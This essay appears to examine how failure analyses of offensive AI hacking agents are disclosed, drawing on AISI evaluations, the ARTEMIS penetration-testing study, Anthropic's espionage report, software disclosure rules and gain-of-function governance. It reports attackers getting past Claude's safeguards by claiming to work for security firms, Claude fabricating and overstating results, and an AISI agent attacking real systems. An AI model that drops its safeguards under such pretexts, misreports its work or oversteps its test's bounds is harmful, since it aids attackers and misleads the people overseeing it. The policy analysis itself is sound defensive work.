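Underestimating what agents can do is more dangerous than overestimating it, because it can persuade a government that it has more time to prepare than it does. AISI found several underestimates in its own results when it examined 6,390 transcripts for *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*. It had given agents based on nine models from two unnamed developers ten attempts at each of 71 private capture-the-flag tasks. The newest model from each developer solved 55% of the tasks at least once, up to four times as many as models from early 2024.

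One model had unusually many very long transcripts, with about 30% of its attempts running to around 800 messages. In those transcripts, 95% of the model's messages were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". It sent most of these refusals through the tool for submitting flags, which it used 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The refusals had been scored as failures. AISI concluded that it could not tell whether the model could solve tasks it had never tried.

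An agent's refusal and its inability have almost opposite implications for a legislator. An agent that lacks a skill will fail for an attacker too, but one that refuses may do the task for someone who disguises the request or removes the safeguard.

Other models tried and then gave up. They declared the task impossible, asked the user for help, or summarized their progress and stopped using their tools. AISI reports that for several agents, about 30% of messages on difficult tasks said in effect that the task couldn't be solved. The newest models hardly ever gave up, so an analysis of this behavior would already have been going out of date when AISI published it.

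Sometimes an agent fails because of a flaw in the test. A bug in any of the software involved, such as the agent's tools, the scaffold or the target, can make a task impossible. Readers of the transcript can then see a capable agent struggling with a broken test, but the score records only a failure. In AISI's study, the scaffold required models to use a tool on every turn and urged them to continue when some did not. These reminders used up part of the models' allowance and may have made them perform worse. AISI thought different instructions might have helped, so part of the apparent weakness may have come from the test.

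AISI did not repeat the tests with these problems fixed, so nobody knows how much the scores would have risen. It also ran some checks on only a sample of the transcripts, and it only spot-checked the AI model that did the scanning. But the refusals were so frequent that a simple keyword search found them. Scanning 90 long transcripts for one type of statement cost about £30, which is little compared with the cost of a policy based on the wrong number.

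AISI published the causes and their frequency, short extracts from the transcripts, and the full instructions for its scanning tool. It withheld the models' names and the exact instructions it had given the agents. It withheld the instructions because disclosing them might slightly affect the validity of future tests, not because attackers might use them. Evaluators elsewhere could learn from the study what to look for and how to look. A minister would learn that scores can mislead but couldn't use the study to question a developer, because it doesn't identify whose models were affected. AISI recommends that evaluators report the results of such checks with every score, which would help ministers more than the study does.

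Transcripts also help when a test goes wrong. After one of its agents attacked real systems in July 2026, AISI began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. It then used automated scanning and expert reading to establish what had happened in all 122 runs. AISI needed good logs to do this, but it didn't need to publish them.

### Agents and professionals on a real network

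Practice tasks leave out much of what makes a real network difficult. For *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (ICLR machine-learning conference, 2026), a Stanford-led team paid ten professionals $2,000 each to test a university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines, then gave the same job to six existing agents and its own agent, ARTEMIS. The team scored each participant on how serious and how technically difficult their findings were.

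The better of two versions of ARTEMIS, an AI agent, came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. Nine of its 11 findings were valid. The other version also submitted 11, but only 6 were valid, even though ARTEMIS checks its findings before submitting them. Eight of the professionals submitted no invalid findings. In one case ARTEMIS mistook a failed login for a successful one. An organisation that replaced its testers with such an agent would save money, since the cheaper version cost about $18 an hour against $60 for a professional, but it would have to spend some of the savings on checking the agent's findings.

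The other agents did much worse. OpenAI's GPT-5 beat five of the ten professionals when it ran inside ARTEMIS and two when it ran inside OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. In a third scaffold, it came last of everyone the team ranked. Yet on the *Cybench* benchmark, GPT-5 solved 48.6% of the tasks inside ARTEMIS and 45.9% inside that third scaffold, a difference the team attributes to chance. A policymaker who regulated models by their benchmark scores alone would have thought the scaffold hardly mattered.

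Refusals also varied with the scaffold. Claude Code and another existing agent refused the job, but ARTEMIS did it using the same underlying models. A report that a model "refused" therefore needs to state which scaffold it was running in.

Defenders can also learn from the failures. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to take control of a Windows machine through a remote-access page, which ARTEMIS missed because it could not easily operate a graphical interface. The same limitation helped it with an older server. Six professionals found a flaw in a server with a modern web page, but none found the same flaw in the older one because their browsers refused to load its outdated page. ARTEMIS used text commands instead of a browser and broke in. An organisation that has forgotten about an old machine, or assumes that nobody will bother with it, can act on this finding without reading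 a transcript. The university fixed all the vulnerabilities before the team published.

The researchers also tested whether ARTEMIS had missed four vulnerabilities because it lacked the skill to find them. They gave it hints of varying strength, with up to two hours at each level, and it found all four vulnerabilities at least once. They concluded that it had trouble noticing where to look rather than carrying out the attack. This matters for policy because a weakness that disappears with a hint offers little protection against an attacker with some expertise.

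The study involved only ten professionals and one university, too few for firm statistical conclusions. The university's IT staff also knew about the test and approved actions they would normally have blocked, so the results are weak evidence of whether defenders would have caught the agents, which is one of the things operators of critical systems most need to know.

### The espionage report and its critics

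Reports on real attacks describe agents facing real defences, but outsiders can rarely check the facts. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations in September 2025. The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins. It estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. The attackers got past Claude's safeguards partly by claiming to work for legitimate security firms.

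Anthropic also reported that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data", for instance by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work or presenting public information as an important discovery. The attackers had to check its results, and Irregular thinks this slowed them down. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, suggests that the false claims might explain why so few of the attacks succeeded. That is plausible, but good defences at some targets would explain the low success rate equally well.

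Anthropic called the false claims an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Within eight months, in July 2026, investigators documented the fully autonomous JadePuffer operation, so a government that had treated the obstacle as a lasting limit would have been wrong.

Many security specialists complained that they could do nothing with Anthropic's report. Investigators normally publish indicators of compromise, traces such as the internet addresses an attacker used or the digital fingerprints of its files, so that other organisations can search their own systems for them. Anthropic published none. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes the researcher Kevin Beaumont criticising this omission, and Murray explains that other organisations therefore could not tell whether the same campaign had hit them. According to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, an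 offensive security specialist known as djnn pointed out that the report did not even explain how a response team could recognise an AI agent on its network.

The blogger mbgsec (2025) complained that the report also gave attackers a "blueprint" for repeating the campaign. That seems exaggerated. Anthropic described the general design of the attackers' system but, as The Stack notes, did not name any of the openly available hacking tools it used.

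Anthropic told the public how the agent had failed but not how to check whether it had attacked them. Its report could have included indicators of compromise, such as the attacker's addresses and files, and still been cautious. These don't help anyone build a better agent, because they describe one attacker's equipment rather than an agent's faults. Their main drawback is that they show attackers what investigators have found, so attackers can change what they use. But Anthropic had already banned the group's accounts, so publishing the indicators would have done little harm. The company did notify victims, the authorities and industry partners. It may have had few indicators to publish, since it saw the attacks mainly through the use of Claude, but it could have explained this.

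The lack of evidence also harmed the policy debate. When US senator Chris Murphy reacted to the report, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told him he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture". LeCun accused Anthropic of frightening people so that governments would regulate open models out of existence. Meta, which published open models, had its own interest in the matter, and Anthropic had an interest in seeming vigilant and technically advanced. With more evidence, Murphy could have asked a neutral expert to judge between them.

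Accounts of successful attacks are often more useful to defenders than accounts of failed ones. The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Threat Actor Compromises* (2026) summarises Amazon's investigation of a Russian-speaking criminal who used commercial AI services to compromise more than 600 FortiGate network security devices in 55 countries. Amazon saw no sign that the attacker had exploited a software flaw. The campaign succeeded because the devices had management ports open to the internet and weak passwords with no second login check. Any organisation can look for these weaknesses, and knowing about them gives attackers little help because they have relied on them for years.

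Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) covers six months of cases, tries to measure how much uplift Claude gave the attackers, and aims to help other developers and governments recognise similar activity. But Attack Surface AI points out that a company's logs do not cover attackers who run open-weight models themselves, and that companies publish only when it suits them. It proposes that governments set up a public exchange to combine evidence from AI developers, cloud companies and others. Such an exchange could also share investigators' restricted findings with people who have no commercial stake in them.

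### How often researchers help defenders

Researchers who build offensive agents often say that they are helping defenders, and Happe and Cito audited 54 papers to check how many do so. They found that 57% of the papers acknowledge that the agent is dual-use, but only 15% report a concrete step against misuse. They counted telling the company concerned about a newly found flaw or a way round a model's safeguards, restricting access to the agent for security reasons, and giving defenders advice specific to AI attackers. The 7% of papers that gave such advice suggested, for example, traps that waste an AI agent's time and ways for monitoring software to recognise the agent.

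Of the 31 papers that acknowledged the danger, 52% offered at least general security advice, compared with 9% of the others, but 15 reported no countermeasure at all. The researchers took much more care to protect their own laboratories, and 91% of the papers describe at least one measure to stop the agent doing damage during the experiment. Only 17 of the 54 papers list attackers among the people the work might affect.

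AI developers are also defenders, since they can block misuse of their models. Nine papers describe getting round a model's safeguards, but none mentions reporting this to the developer. Three other teams did contact developers about dangerous abilities they had observed. A private report would give the developer a chance to fix the problem without alerting attackers to it.

The 7% figure probably makes the papers look less useful than they are. Happe and Cito note that most of the agents repeat well-known attacks, and the general security advice in some of the other papers would help against these. Amazon's findings support this, because a second login check protects a device whether or not the person guessing the password has an AI agent. General advice is also likely to stay useful longer than a trap that depends on a particular weakness in current agents. However, most of the papers give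 neither kind of advice.

The audit measured what researchers reported, so some may have taken precautions that their papers don't mention. It also excluded benchmarks and capability evaluations, so the 15% and 7% describe papers that introduce new agents, not failure analyses such as the one by Yu and colleagues. Nobody has yet done a similar count for failure analyses. Several security conferences now require authors to discuss possible harm, but Happe and Cito expect many to comply by describing the danger without reducing it.

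Happe and Cito present their audit as intelligence for defenders. They advise defenders to assume that an attacker's model will not refuse harmful requests. They also urge researchers to report ways round a model's safeguards to its developer and allow time for a response before publishing them. They had to read 54 papers about offensive agents to produce this advice, but none of it tells an attacker how to improve an agent.

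## How far the rules for disclosing software vulnerabilities apply

Happe and Cito advise warning a model's developer before publishing a way around its safeguards. This follows the custom in computer security, where decades of argument about when to publish flaws in other people's software have produced rules with deadlines counted in days. AI researchers on both sides of the GPT-2 debate borrowed from those rules. Whether a rule also suits failure analyses depends on why security researchers adopted it.

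### From full disclosure to deadlines

Many security practitioners favoured full disclosure because they thought defenders needed to know about a flaw at once and that publicity would force the vendor to act. Vendors preferred private reports before any publication, as did the emergency response teams that pass reports between researchers and companies. Coordinated disclosure is a compromise in which the researcher tells the vendor first and publishes once the vendor has released a fix or a deadline has passed.

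The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a government-funded American centre that has coordinated such reports since 1988, announced in 2000 that from 9 October it would publish vulnerabilities 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed (CERT/CC 2000). Its current *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* keeps this rule but allows the centre to publish earlier if attackers are already using the flaw, or later if the fix requires changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system. The centre considers 45 days hard enough for a large organisation to meet and doubts that a shorter limit would help. It also won't wait indefinitely for a patch, because people who discover a flaw often publish it themselves when they see no other way to make the vendor act.

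CERT/CC also limited how much it published. Government Technology reported that under the new policy the centre would continue to withhold exploits, the code that shows how to use a flaw. Readers would learn what a product's flaw was but would not get a working attack.

Google Project Zero (2019), a Google team that searches for unknown flaws in widely used software, gave vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before it published the details. It set this deadline because Google's researchers had let vendors choose the publication date for over a decade, and many fixes took more than six months while some never came. From 2021, if a vendor released a fix within the 90 days, the team waited 30 days after the fix before publishing, so that users could install the patch. If not, it published at the deadline, with up to 14 days' grace for a vendor that had a patch nearly ready. When a vendor refused to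 fix a flaw, the team published the details without waiting.

In July 2025 the team began to announce each report within about a week of making it. The notice, which Willis (2025) calls "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers", lists the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but gives no technical details. Willis explains that a flaw in a chip maker's driver may affect phones from many companies, which can't press for a fix, or pass it on to users, if they don't know that one is due.

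### What deadlines have achieved

By July 2025, Project Zero had set a 90-day deadline for 2,131 vulnerabilities. Vendors had fixed 95.5% of them in time, and Project Zero had published the other 95 vulnerabilities before users could get a patch. One vendor became 40% faster at responding over seven years, and another began releasing security updates twice as often.

These figures show that vendors can meet a deadline, but they are weaker evidence that the deadline made them faster. The team had no comparison group and chose the two examples itself. It also acknowledges that some vendors put its reports ahead of others that came without a deadline, so part of the gain may have come from slower fixes for flaws that other people reported. The contrast with the earlier decade is more persuasive because Google's researchers reported flaws in both periods, although the software industry changed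 in other ways between them.

Some vendors still miss the deadline. On 3 November 2026, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, the public list of early notices, had 44 reports awaiting a fix and six more past their deadline. Five of those six were about Google's own Android and Pixel products.

Google Project Zero also argues that publishing a few unpatched flaws hardly helps attackers in the short term. A report usually covers one part of a longer chain of flaws, and anyone able to do the considerable work of completing the chain could probably find another flaw to use instead. The team says that opportunistic attackers reuse its reports at much the same rate whether or not a patch exists, but it gives no numbers. It also says that some attackers wait for published flaws that need little further work, or for someone to leak a finished exploit, so its argument applies less the more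 complete a publication is.

That argument predates the recent jump in AI's hacking skill, and it depends on the great effort needed to turn a report into an attack. Silvanovich (2026), writing for the same team in *Policy and Disclosure*, now expects attackers to work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately.

### AI-found vulnerabilities and the new deadlines

Software maintainers have received far more vulnerability reports since researchers began searching for flaws with language models. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a message to an open-source security mailing list, Stanley (2026) describes "a seemingly unending deluge". According to Happe and colleagues, the project behind cURL, a data-transfer tool that runs on billions of devices, stopped paying rewards for reports in early 2026. Only 5% of the reports it received in 2025 were valid, compared with a long-run rate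 of 15%. The quality has since improved, but the workload has not fallen. The project's founder, Daniel Stenberg, says the maintainers now spend hours a day on good reports.

Anthropic publishes a running count of the vulnerabilities that its models have found in open-source software. By 2 November 2026 it had reported 5,087 to 680 projects, and as far as it knew the maintainers had patched 629, or about 12%. The share is low partly because many of the reports are recent. More than 3,000 went to maintainers without an outside firm checking them first, so some may be false alarms. Even so, thousands of reported flaws were waiting for volunteers to deal with them.

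Keeping a flaw secret also protects users less when several people are likely to find it with the same tools. The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* page says that anyone who found a flaw with AI help "must treat it as public", because several researchers tend to report such flaws to the security team at once, often on the same day. The kernel's developers make an exception for the reproducer, the code that triggers the flaw. They want reporters to mention that they have one and give it privately to maintainers who ask. Stanley was tempted to give up embargoes altogether for flaws found with AI. Coopersmith (2026) replied on the same list that the kernel's developers and the makers of three programs that run the internet's address system seemed to agree.

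Two prominent policies changed within four days of each other in November 2026. Silvanovich announced that Project Zero would publish every report a fixed number of days after sending it, whether or not the vendor had fixed the flaw. The team now finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and it can no longer negotiate over each one. It will shorten the period in stages, because vendors warned that a sudden change would expose users while companies were still learning to work faster. Anthropic shortened its own period for the same reason in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). It no longer assumes that people write fixes at human speed or that nobody else is likely to find the same flaw.

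| Policy | When the details become public | If no patch exists |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC, since 2000 | 45 days after the report | Publishes anyway |
| Project Zero, 2021 to November 2026 | 30 days after a fix | Publishes after 90 days, with up to 14 days' grace |
| Project Zero, since 13 November 2026 | 90 days after the report, falling to 60 in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028 | Publishes anyway |
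| Anthropic, reports before 2027 | 90 days after the report, with full technical details 45 days after a patch | Publishes after 90 days |
| Anthropic, reports from 1 January 2027 | 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, with full technical details 30 days after a patch | Publishes at the deadline, with extensions possible |
| Linux kernel, flaws found with AI | At once, without the reproducer | Publishes anyway |

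All the organisations in the table make exceptions, usually for flaws that attackers are already using or that are unusually hard to fix.

### An owner, a patch and a deadline

Suppose the researchers in the bakery example followed the software rules exactly. They would report the missing Danish dictionary to the scaffold's maintainers, wait for them to add one, and publish the details a month later. Once the dictionary was added, every thief who used the scaffold could read the bakery's folders, even though everyone involved in the disclosure had acted responsibly. The same steps would have protected the recipe if the researchers had reported a flaw in the bakery's own software.

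Disclosing a fault in an offensive AI agent has different results from disclosing a software vulnerability, because fixing the agent makes its attack work. Shevlane and Dafoe describe how quick, automatic patches help defenders after a software vulnerability is disclosed, but patching an offensive agent this way helps the attacker.

A patch also reveals the flaw it fixes, since anyone can compare the old version of a program with the new one. Project Zero treats a public patch to source code as roughly equivalent to publishing the flaw. Similarly, a team that keeps its diagnosis of an agent's failures private but releases the improved agent has in effect published the diagnosis, because a coding model can compare the two versions and describe the difference. If the team thinks the diagnosis is too dangerous to publish, it should hold back the improved agent as well.

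A disclosure deadline puts pressure on a vendor, which faces bad publicity and angry customers if it misses the date. No one faces that pressure over a failure analysis. The bakery didn't build the agent, and the agent's developers wouldn't help the bakery by hurrying.

However, the lack of a patch can't justify withholding a failure analysis on its own. CERT/CC has been willing to publish vulnerabilities without a patch since 2000, and Project Zero no longer makes its decision depend on one. But security researchers have reasons for publishing unpatched flaws, and some of these reasons apply poorly to agents. One is that publication puts pressure on vendors, and that pressure is absent with agents.

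Another is that attackers have probably found the flaw already. This applies to agents up to a point. If several researchers find the same bug on the same day because they use the same models, people who use the same model to run attacks will probably see it fail in the same places. The similar failures of Claude Code and the Turin team's own best design fit this, even though the two used different models. But the kernel developers' experience concerns finding flaws, whereas a failure analysis also explains a failure, which takes more work. Nobody seems to have measured how often two teams independently reach the same diagnosis, though it would be easy enough to give several groups the same transcripts and compare their explanations.

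Security researchers also publish unpatched flaws because people can often protect themselves without a patch, for example by switching off the vulnerable feature. A failure analysis helps defenders in a similar way when it shows which ordinary precautions, such as a second login check, hindered the agent. Defenders need only a general account of the agent's failures to learn this.

Project Zero's argument that a report covers only one part of an attack is also less reassuring when the report is about an agent. An attacker who reads about one flaw in a phone still has to find the other flaws and combine them. An agent that fails may already do everything else correctly, and in the bakery's case only the dictionary was missing.

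### Whom to warn first

Happe and colleagues consider coordinated disclosure practically infeasible for offensive agents because such agents differ from conventional exploits. Someone who writes an exploit can contact the target's owner and withhold the exploit until the owner has patched the flaw, or even until customers have installed the patch. The builder of a general-purpose agent has no particular vendor to contact and no patch to wait for.

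Nobody can warn all the possible targets of an offensive AI agent. Large-scale coordination does exist for other kinds of disclosure. Project Zero allowed 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, a pair of hardware flaws that affected processors from several makers, and Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* commits the company to warning every affected project when the same flaw turns up in many of them. But in both cases someone could list the makers, and each maker could change its own product. An agent that is good at guessing passwords threatens everyone with a weak password, and nobody could list all those people.

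Researchers may still have someone to tell about a finding that has no patch. CERT/CC's *CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* describes coordination as repeatedly asking what to do with a piece of information and who else should have it, until there is nothing left to do and nobody left to tell. Researchers can ask those questions about any finding.

For an offensive agent, the obvious vendor to notify is the model's developer, which can watch for the behaviour that researchers describe, tighten its safeguards and close accounts. Happe and colleagues overlook this because they look for the vendor among the agent's targets. Their argument is stronger for open-weight models, although the developers of those models can still decide what to do about their next model.

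Some failure analyses also expose flaws in an identifiable vendor's product. If an agent failed only because a security product crashed and took the network down, the product's maker should hear about the crash before the analysis is published. A failed run may also reveal an unknown flaw in the software the agent was attacking, which is why MobileCybench's team is delaying part of its release. Happe and colleagues themselves insist that vulnerabilities found by an agent go through ordinary disclosure, since the vendor should get the same warning whether a person or a model found the flaw.

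Their argument is also about releasing agents, which attackers can use the same day. A failure analysis harms nobody until someone reads it and uses it to repair an agent, so there is more time for a warning to be useful. Even if coordination is impossible, that alone doesn't favour publishing everything, because a builder who can't warn the potential victims might equally decide to publish less.

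### What carries over

Of the rules for disclosing software vulnerabilities, private notice to the developer carries over best to AI models, provided that researchers consider what they send. A developer who learns that its model nearly completed an attack may train the fault away, which makes the model more useful to everyone, including attackers. The notice helps defenders when it leads the developer to strengthen safeguards before the fault is fixed. Researchers should therefore send it to the people responsible for safeguards and explain which dangerous ability the fault is holding back. Maintainers of open-source scaffolds usually cannot monitor their users, so warning them first would improve the agent without protecting anyone.

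A developer may also ignore the notice. Under its new rules, Anthropic will aim to refer a flaw to an outside coordinator if the maintainer has not replied after 15 days. A government institute such as AISI could act as the coordinator for failure analyses, since it already deals with the main developers. It would need to guard against a flood of reports like the one that hit software maintainers, because tools that read transcripts can produce diagnoses faster than anyone can check them. Anthropic says that human review limits how fast it reports flaws, and it agrees on a pace with a project before sending many reports. Researchers with a hundred machine-written diagnoses should check them and send only the few that matter.

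A fixed delay before publication also suits failure analyses, but its length needs a different justification. The 90-day and 45-day limits for software vulnerabilities reflect how long a vendor needs to write and distribute a patch. With a failure analysis, the delay is most useful for letting the AI developer adjust monitoring and safeguards, which should take no more than 30 to 90 days. The fault would take longer to disappear from the models attackers can download, which lag several months behind the newest ones. The delay would mainly affect companies and institutes that publish within days of a test, since university papers appear slowly anyway.

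Tying publication instead to when downloadable models stop making the mistake would track the danger more closely, but Project Zero's experience shows that such rules are hard to apply. The team often had to exchange several messages with a vendor to agree on whether a flaw was fixed, and eventually stopped basing its decision on that. A date is cruder, but anyone can check whether it has passed. The researchers would then have to request any extension, which evidence that the fault persists could justify.

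Early notice without details is also easy to copy. An institute could announce within a week that it had tested a certain model on a certain range and would publish its analysis by a given date. Other evaluators would know whom to ask, and the public would know that an analysis existed before anyone could suppress it. Taken together, though, such notices can show an attacker where a skilled team has been finding flaws. Of the 44 reports on Project Zero's list in early November, 30 concerned Apple's image-handling software. A notice about an agent should leave out the fault's category and whether anyone has found a repair.

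Anthropic's public ledger goes further in separating notice from detail. For each finding, Anthropic first publishes only a date and a hash, a digital fingerprint like the one the *Unvalidated Trust* team used. It adds the severity once it has told the maintainer, and names the project and the type of flaw only when the disclosure period ends. If it withdraws a finding, the hash stays on the list. On 2 November 2026 the ledger had 7,349 entries. A team could commit to a sensitive repair in the same way without revealing that the repair exists, whereas an entry in Navaie's public log might reveal it. Critics would still have nothing specific to challenge until the team revealed the contents, so the ledger would need deadlines for revealing them.

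The rule that secrecy ends by default may be the most valuable part of the software model. It puts the burden on whoever wants to keep something private, whereas an academic team today can withhold its transcripts forever by doing nothing. Project Zero granted extensions in only 10 of 2,103 cases, and it listed each one with the number of days.

Security practice doesn't always require full disclosure, though. The Linux kernel's security team publishes the fix but keeps the report, the discussion and any exploit confidential indefinitely unless the reporter agrees to release them. A cautious team could treat a failure analysis similarly, publishing its advice to defenders but never the repair to the agent. The analogy is imperfect because the kernel's fix protects people completely once they install it, while general advice does not. But it suggests that permanent secrecy can be reasonable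 for details useful only to attackers, as long as the evidence other scientists need becomes public on a set date.

Someone also has to enforce a disclosure deadline. When Anthropic shortened its deadlines in November 2026, it disclosed that some of the serious vulnerabilities it had reported were past the old 90-day limit and still unpublished. It gave the maintainers another 30 days. That may well have been the kindest decision for overworked volunteers, but Anthropic could make it alone because it had written the rule and nobody else was responsible for applying it.

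## Who decides: lessons from gain-of-function research and conference ethics rules

Software disclosure rules set deadlines for publishing a finding, but they seldom require anyone to judge whether it is too dangerous to publish at all. Virologists and the American government had to make that judgement in a 2011 dispute over gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities, such as easier transmission. Security researchers now face a similar question, mainly through the ethics rules of the conferences where they publish.

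### The bird flu papers

H5N1 is a strain of bird flu that had killed over half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. Scientists worried that a mutation might change this. Ron Fouchier, at the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, separately tested whether it could. Each altered the virus until it passed through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a substitute for people. The American government funded both projects.

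Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011, before any journal had published it. According to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, he said that a "stupid" experiment had worked and that this was "very bad news". He then submitted his paper to *Science*, while Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*.

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the American government on research that others could misuse, reviewed both papers that autumn. Accounts differ on who requested the review. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* attributes the request to the editors of the two journals and adds that there was no precedent for withholding publicly funded results after submission because of possible misuse. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States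 Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, attributes the request to government officials. The board had no legal power over publication.

In December 2011 the board unanimously advised against publishing either paper in full. It recommended tiered release instead. The journals would leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments, and *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* describes a plan to give those details to authorised researchers.

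According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the board was mainly concerned about misuse. It thought the benefits for vaccines, treatments and bird monitoring did not justify the risk of helping someone make a weapon. It was less concerned, at least initially, about accidents in laboratories that tried to repeat the work. Its chair said the board did not want to withhold the information from anyone with a legitimate need for it.

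Fouchier replied that the people monitoring birds needed the full results. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* quotes him as saying that a country that found the mutations in the wild should "act very aggressively to stamp out the outbreaks". He accepted that bioterrorism could be a problem but thought terrorists had many easier options than such difficult genetic engineering.

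The mutations resemble the fifth level of detail in a failure analysis, since they gave the virus a new ability. Flu monitors needed this level of detail to recognise the same mutations in nature. Few defenders need to know how someone repaired an offensive agent, because the precautions against it stay much the same. Fouchier's argument from defence therefore supports publishing repairs less than it supported publishing his mutations.

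The board's plan lasted about three months. In February 2012, after a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries signed a letter calling for full publication. A few days later, American officials asked the board to consider revised manuscripts with more information about how easily the viruses spread. In March the board reversed its advice, voting unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

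Board members had come to think the research was less dangerous than it first seemed, though the six votes against publishing Fouchier's paper show that the new information had not reassured everyone. In *One Study, Two Paths*, board member Ken Berns, a virologist, gave another reason for allowing publication. He said the board "couldn't make redaction work" because there was no good international system for sending the details to people who needed them, and no agency would take on the job. Members who voted to publish therefore had to choose between publishing everything and leaving people monitoring flu without information that might help them.

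Meanwhile, in January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers voluntarily agreed to a 60-day pause on experiments that might make H5N1 spread more easily between mammals. They extended the pause, then ended it after a year, when they judged that some countries had settled the conditions for resuming safely. The pause gave officials time to write rules, but it could not affect the two papers because their experiments were already finished.

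### From publication to funding

Epstein points out that the dispute revealed that the United States had no general policy on creating pathogens that could cause a pandemic. Officials filled the gap mainly through funding decisions, where they had power that the board lacked. In March 2012 the government told agencies to assess the risks of proposed work with any of 15 pathogens and toxins if it might have one of seven effects, such as making a pathogen spread more easily. An agency could refuse to fund a project if it could not reduce the risks enough.

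In February 2013 the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a stricter framework for H5N1 experiments like those of Fouchier and Kawaoka. Each proposal had to meet seven criteria and win approval from officials above the agency funding it. One criterion was that the researchers would probably be able to share their findings widely. Officials thus had to consider before the work began, rather than when a paper reached a journal, whether the results would be safe to publish.

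Another criterion was that the virus could arise through natural evolution. Epstein calls this the "No Blue Sky" principle and considers it the most important of the seven. A pathogen that would never otherwise exist threatens people only if it escapes from the research, so studying it brings much risk and little benefit. A similar test could apply to offensive agents. Studying an ability that attackers will probably soon have helps defenders prepare, but giving an agent one that attackers were unlikely to gain creates a new threat.

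Laboratory accidents prompted the next change, a White House pause in October 2014 on funding for experiments that might make influenza, MERS or SARS viruses more harmful or easier to catch through the air. The pause covered every government agency, with an exception for urgent work. Earlier that year, American government laboratories had reported shipping live anthrax by mistake, finding forgotten vials of smallpox virus and contaminating a mild flu culture with H5N1, though none of these incidents involved an enhanced pathogen.

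The Cambridge Working Group wanted researchers to stop creating potential pandemic pathogens until someone had made a credible, quantitative assessment of the risks and benefits. A rival group, Scientists for Science, which included Fouchier and Kawaoka, said that laboratories could do the work safely and that its results were too unpredictable to assess accurately in this way. Unpredictability is a fair objection to precise numbers, but it makes the risks as uncertain as the benefits.

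After commissioning a risk-benefit analysis and holding consultations, the government issued general guidance in January 2017. The health department's framework followed in December, and the pause ended after more than three years. The framework extended senior officials' review from particular flu strains to any enhanced pathogen that might cause a pandemic. In May 2024 the government combined its rules for these pathogens with those for other dual-use biology. Epstein criticises the 2024 policy for dropping the "No Blue Sky" principle and notes that, like its predecessors, it covered only government-funded research.

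President Trump ordered a tougher approach to gain-of-function research in May 2025. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much American medical research, then cancelled its support for "dangerous gain-of-function research" by foreign organisations in countries of concern or without adequate oversight. According to the notice reproduced by the University of Maine, NIH suspended its support for all other dangerous gain-of-function research until a new policy was in place.

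The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), released on 20 July, bans federal funding for experiments that have a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, such as greater transmissibility or resistance to treatment, if serious harm to society could follow. Work that could produce such an outcome can be funded only after an independent body reviews it. The body should give its advice within 90 days where practicable. Researchers must keep checking their work, stop it if it may fall under the ban, and tell the funding agency within 24 hours. Those who fail to report may lose federal funding for up to five years.

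Officials left publication largely to the journals. They suggested that editors consider reviewing papers on potentially dangerous work more strictly than usual, and they listed notifying a journal early among the precautions a research team might take. They also exempted purely computational research, unless it involves a foreign country or organisation of concern. A White House group will still monitor work that combines biology with AI. Private research is also outside the ban, but institutions that receive federal money must report such work to their main funding agency each year.

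Many microbiologists think the ban goes too far. The American Society for Microbiology said the government should invest in safe laboratories instead of prohibiting research that could help detect and treat disease, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* (2026). SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who want tighter rules fear the vague wording will make it harder to know what they may do.

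NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) announced the policy to grant holders on 28 July. In mid-November, when agencies' detailed guidance was due, Harvard Medical School still listed as paused the projects NIH had flagged. Some of the affected researchers have therefore waited about 18 months to learn whether they may continue.

### A third party that chooses the readers

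The system that Berns found missing in 2012 now exists for at least one study. Companies that make DNA to order screen customers' requests for dangerous sequences, and governments increasingly rely on this screening. According to Harvard Medical School, from July 2027 researchers with NIH funding must buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that follow a new national screening policy.

In October 2025, a Microsoft-led team including Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz published *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* in *Science*. The paper examines gaps in this screening, so it is a failure analysis of a defence. Before publishing, the team worked with the makers of screening software on improvements, as a security researcher would with a vendor.

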